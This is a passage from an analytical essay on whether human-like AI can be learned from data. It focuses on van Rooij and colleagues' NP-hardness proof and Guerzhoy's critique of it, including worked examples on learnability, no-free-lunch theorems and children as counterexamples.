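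That gap has shrunk quickly. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the first figure as the fair comparison between models, but the difference between the two suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from how the system keeps track of what it has found out, and not from what training put into its weights. These results make the test poor evidence that the narrow methods can't handle novelty, though it could have supported that claim in March. They still don't show that these methods learn from as little experience as people do, because the model had an enormous amount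 of training before it saw its first game.

In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is about one design and does not reject the argument from the brain. He has long proposed systems that learn to predict what happens in the world from video and other sensory data, and he would train their deep networks by backpropagation, as large language models are.

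## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

LeCun's objection concerns one kind of system. A group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, makes a far more general claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the group says it has proved that no method of learning from human data, including methods not yet invented, can produce human-like AI with realistic resources.

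Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a human-like program exists, but they claim that nobody could find it by learning. If they are right, the fourth premise of the argument from the brain is false when applied to building a human-level learner by training a machine on what people do.

### An engineer with perfect data

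Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method. The program must fit in her computer's limited memory, but at least one program that behaves like a person is small enough to fit.

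They also set her a very low standard. Her program only has to choose something a person might do noticeably more often than a random choice would. Suppose people might show 20 of 1,000 possible behaviours in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 2% of the time, and a program that manages 3% could pass. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, only noticeably often.

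In symbols, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits from a source $\mathcal D$, $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in $s$. Dr. Ingenia needs a program $A$, no longer than $K$ bits, such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n),$$

and her method must find one with probability at least $\delta(n)$. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random choice. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

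### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^3$. If every method needs something like $2^n$ steps, the problem is intractable. At $n=10$, both $n^3$ and $2^n$ are about 1,000. At $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. A computer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish that many.

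AI-by-Learning is intractable in the sense of being NP-hard: a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems, called NP, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, even ones that make random choices, but nobody has proved it.

The difficulty is in finding the program, not running it. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thinking may be fast to compute, and their result still holds if it is.

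### Telling a perfect program from a coin toss

They prove it by way of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces questions with yes-or-no answers, and someone promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no program of that length does better than tossing a coin, except by a vanishingly small margin. The task is to decide which. In symbols, either some program $M$ of at most $k$ bits has

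$$\Pr[M(x)=y]=1, \qquad\text{or every such } M \text{ has}\qquad \Pr[M(x)=y]\le \tfrac12 + \frac{1}{2^{n^c}},$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

These cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are so different. Suppose the answers come from a good cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key gets every answer right, but the answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Trying all the keys at $10^{18}$ a second would take about eleven trillion years. The cipher is only an illustration, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in general.

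Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Give the method examples from the yes-or-no source, treating each question as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

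If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find one that beats chance. Suppose one run in ten produces a program that is right 60% of the time. Fifty runs then have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one such program, and 2,000 fresh examples are enough to tell 60% from 50% reliably. If no program beats chance, the method can't produce one that does. Either way, Dr. Ingenia almost certainly gets the right answer quickly. But Hirahara proved that this can't be done quickly, so she can't have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

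### The conclusions they draw

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like and will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply this claim to language, perception and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They also argue that engineers can't build a mind piece by piece, because quickly learning the pieces and joining them would be a quick way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

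To the objection that current systems seem to work well, they reply that the likeness to humans disappears under rigorous tests. Some systems do fail such tests, but that would also happen if today's methods merely needed improvement. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This would be fair if the theorem applied to real systems, but it means that a good test result could never count against their claim.

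They even claim that existing systems fall short of the theorem's own low standard, which is hard to believe. If the behaviour is saying the next word, and 50 of 50,000 words would sound natural, a random choice succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a phone's autocomplete does far better than that.

They could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex. But then it leaves open how hard the problem is at the level of complexity that people deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar general objection, that results in complexity theory are mainly about the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general methods. The theorem does concern limiting behaviour and fully general methods, but it also covers methods that use chance.

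### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof doesn't establish the claim. He noticed that nothing in the mathematics refers to people. One could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, even though neural networks learned to do it more than ten years ago.

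One could answer that they managed it despite the problem being intractable, so Guerzhoy gives a simpler example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would make this problem intractable too. Yet a learner that considers only rules of the form "is the average below $t$?" has just 256 to choose from. By the formula for Valiant's kind of guarantee, 855 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, and a computer can check 256 rules almost instantly.

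Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the symbol $\mathcal D$, which has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal D$ is the source of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any source that a fast process could sample from. The proof needs the second meaning because Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on the yes-or-no source from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour very well might still fail on a cipher, and then she couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

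Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if the method must learn from any source, as the paper's appendix requires. But such a method would have to learn any rule that a fast program could follow, and researchers have known since Valiant's work in the 1980s that this is infeasible. Human behaviour is much more structured. For instance, the moves people make in chess games mostly follow the rules of chess.

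He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. No known method is fast on every list, but a fast method exists if each condition mentions at most two choices. So a particular list isn't necessarily hard to solve just because the general problem is hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a low standard. Those concessions make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on every source makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that her task is easier overall than the real one.

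### Inductive biases and free lunches

Guerzhoy also thinks that any repaired proof would have to take account of inductive biases. This is because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learner does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations. If a learner has seen the right answers for seven of them, exactly two rules fit, one giving "yes" for the eighth and one giving "no". If both rules are equally likely, every learner is right about the eighth half the time. A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones.

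The obstacle in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is a lack of time, whereas in the no-free-lunch case the learner lacks information. In AI-by-Learning, a short program that works is known to exist, and the examples may be enough to identify a good one. If each situation has one right answer and the program has 1,000 bits, about 7,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, by the same formula as before. But the learner doesn't have time to search through $10^{301}$ programs. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as astronomical time, but the claim about samples doesn't follow from the theorem in this case.

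A suitable bias can remove this obstacle too. Suppose there are 50 switches, and a light is on when an odd number of the switches in some unknown set are up. There are about $10^{15}$ possible sets, so trying them one at a time is slow. But a learner that assumes the rule has this form can treat each example as an equation and solve the equations together. About 60 random examples and a few hundred thousand steps will almost always be enough.

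Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia choose a class of programs to search, such as neural networks, as long as the class isn't too limited. This choice is one sort of bias. But they don't let her assume anything about which programs in that class are likely to match human behaviour. Guerzhoy admits that nobody may ever discover a good bias for learning human behaviour. He says only that nobody has proved this impossible, and doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable.

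### How the authors have restated the result

Van Rooij had described the theorem more cautiously before the paper came out. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature that reported on one of her talks, she and her colleagues presented it as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper's abstract omits that condition, which concerns the models, whereas Guerzhoy objects to the lack of assumptions on the data.

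According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij argue that the source of the data isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to produce its examples. This is the closest thing to an answer about the data, but he replies that it excludes very little, since a fast process can just as easily produce nonsense that no person would ever say.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the result in a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing his objection. They wrote that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the journal version, they replaced "possibly" with "realistically" and limited the claim to "domain-general" approximation, meaning approximation across all the kinds of situation that people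 can handle.

A footnote in the preprint makes a similar concession, that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks". This doesn't answer the brightness example, even though that task is about as narrow as a task can be, because the proof never uses the breadth of human thinking. The behaviours in its crucial step are only "yes" and "no". If the proof showed that learning broad abilities is intractable, it would show the same for narrow ones.

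### Whether children are a counterexample

Many people would object more directly that children grow up to think and behave like humans in about twenty years, so learning to do so can't be intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss children in their main text, but their distinction between running a program and finding it gives them part of an answer. Someone who has the key to a cipher can use it instantly, but that doesn't make the key easier to find. Likewise, an adult brain is no counterexample, because it already runs the program for human thinking. A child is a better one, because a newborn can't yet do what an adult does.

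However, most of what a child does is not AI-by-Learning. She acts, sees what happens, and feels pain or hunger, as well as learning from what other people do. Evolution also gave her a learning system and some useful structure to start from. Nobody scores her on how well she matches a sample of human behaviour. Whatever she does counts as human behaviour because she is human, so she can't fail Dr. Ingenia's test, and passing it isn't evidence that she solved a hard search problem.

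Language is different because being human doesn't determine which one a child will speak. A baby born in Lisbon and adopted by a family in Osaka will grow up speaking Japanese, which she must learn from the people around her, who show her what speakers say in which situations. This is quite close to AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language, and they let Dr. Ingenia use any method, which would include the child's. So children are good evidence against the claim that every method of learning a human language from examples is intractable. But they are not a counterexample to the theorem, because it is about methods that work on every source, and no child could learn a cipher by listening to it.

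Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that evolution did the hard part, and that engineers don't have what it produced. The difficulty would then be in finding the right starting state for a learner, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is. Evolution didn't find that state by solving AI-by-Learning, since there was no human behaviour to sample before there were humans.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a separate objection based on evolution. The Earth, a physical system, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or P equals NP, contrary to the widespread belief that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding them. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that belief.

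This objection works against the 2024 abstract's statement that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable, because evolution created some. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because evolution had no target. A hundred coin tosses produce a sequence that had one chance in $10^{30}$ of coming up, but they don't solve a hard problem, because any other sequence would have done as well. Evolution might also have produced any of a vast number of creatures, and we don't know how many of them would have had something like language. And we could only be discussing the question on a planet where such creatures had evolved.

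How much the example of children proves therefore depends on what "learning from data" means:

| Meaning of "learning from data" | Do children do it? | What their example shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning any rule that a short, fast program could follow, from examples alone | No | Nothing against the theorem |
| Learning a human language from examples of its use, with any starting state | Yes, though they also interact with speakers | That a feasible method exists |
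| Using any experience to get better at something (the broad sense of machine learning) | Yes | That this can lead to human-level ability |
| Training current neural networks on recorded text | No | Nothing either way |

The theorem is about the first of these, while van Rooij and colleagues' predictions about AI companies are mostly about the last. Whether those predictions come true depends on how well such training works in practice.

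### What a proof about people would need

The theorem does establish a limit on learning without assumptions. If the usual beliefs about NP are right, no fast method can learn every rule that a short, fast program could follow, even if it only has to do slightly better than chance. So an engineer would be wrong to claim that her method will eventually learn anything, given enough examples. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved that human-like AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

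To extend the proof to people, they would have to replace "any source" with a mathematical description of human behaviour. A single fixed source would not be enough, because if some program generates human behaviour, as they grant, then a method that ignores the data and prints that program solves the problem almost at once. Nobody knows the program, but a problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. So they would need a family of sources of growing complexity, such as all the languages and customs that people could grow up with, and would have to show that hard problems can appear among them.

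Guerzhoy considers one way to do this. People can follow algorithms, so human behaviour includes tasks such as enciphering a message by hand, and a learner can't predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine that fails at this is no less human-like. If the data included the person's working on paper, or the algorithm itself, the learning problem might become much easier. People also may not be able to carry out every algorithm in their heads, because their working memory is so limited.

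Any such family has a more basic problem. If it contains sources that no child could learn from, the difficulty of learning it doesn't distinguish machines from people. If it contains only sources that children can learn from, the child's method works on all of them, and van Rooij and colleagues have granted that human thinking is a computation and may be a fast one. A proof could still succeed if it relied on something that children have and the machine lacks. For example, it might show that recordings of what people do are not enough for a learner that can't ask questions or try things out. That would be an interesting result about learning from recordings, but engineers could respond by letting the machine interact.
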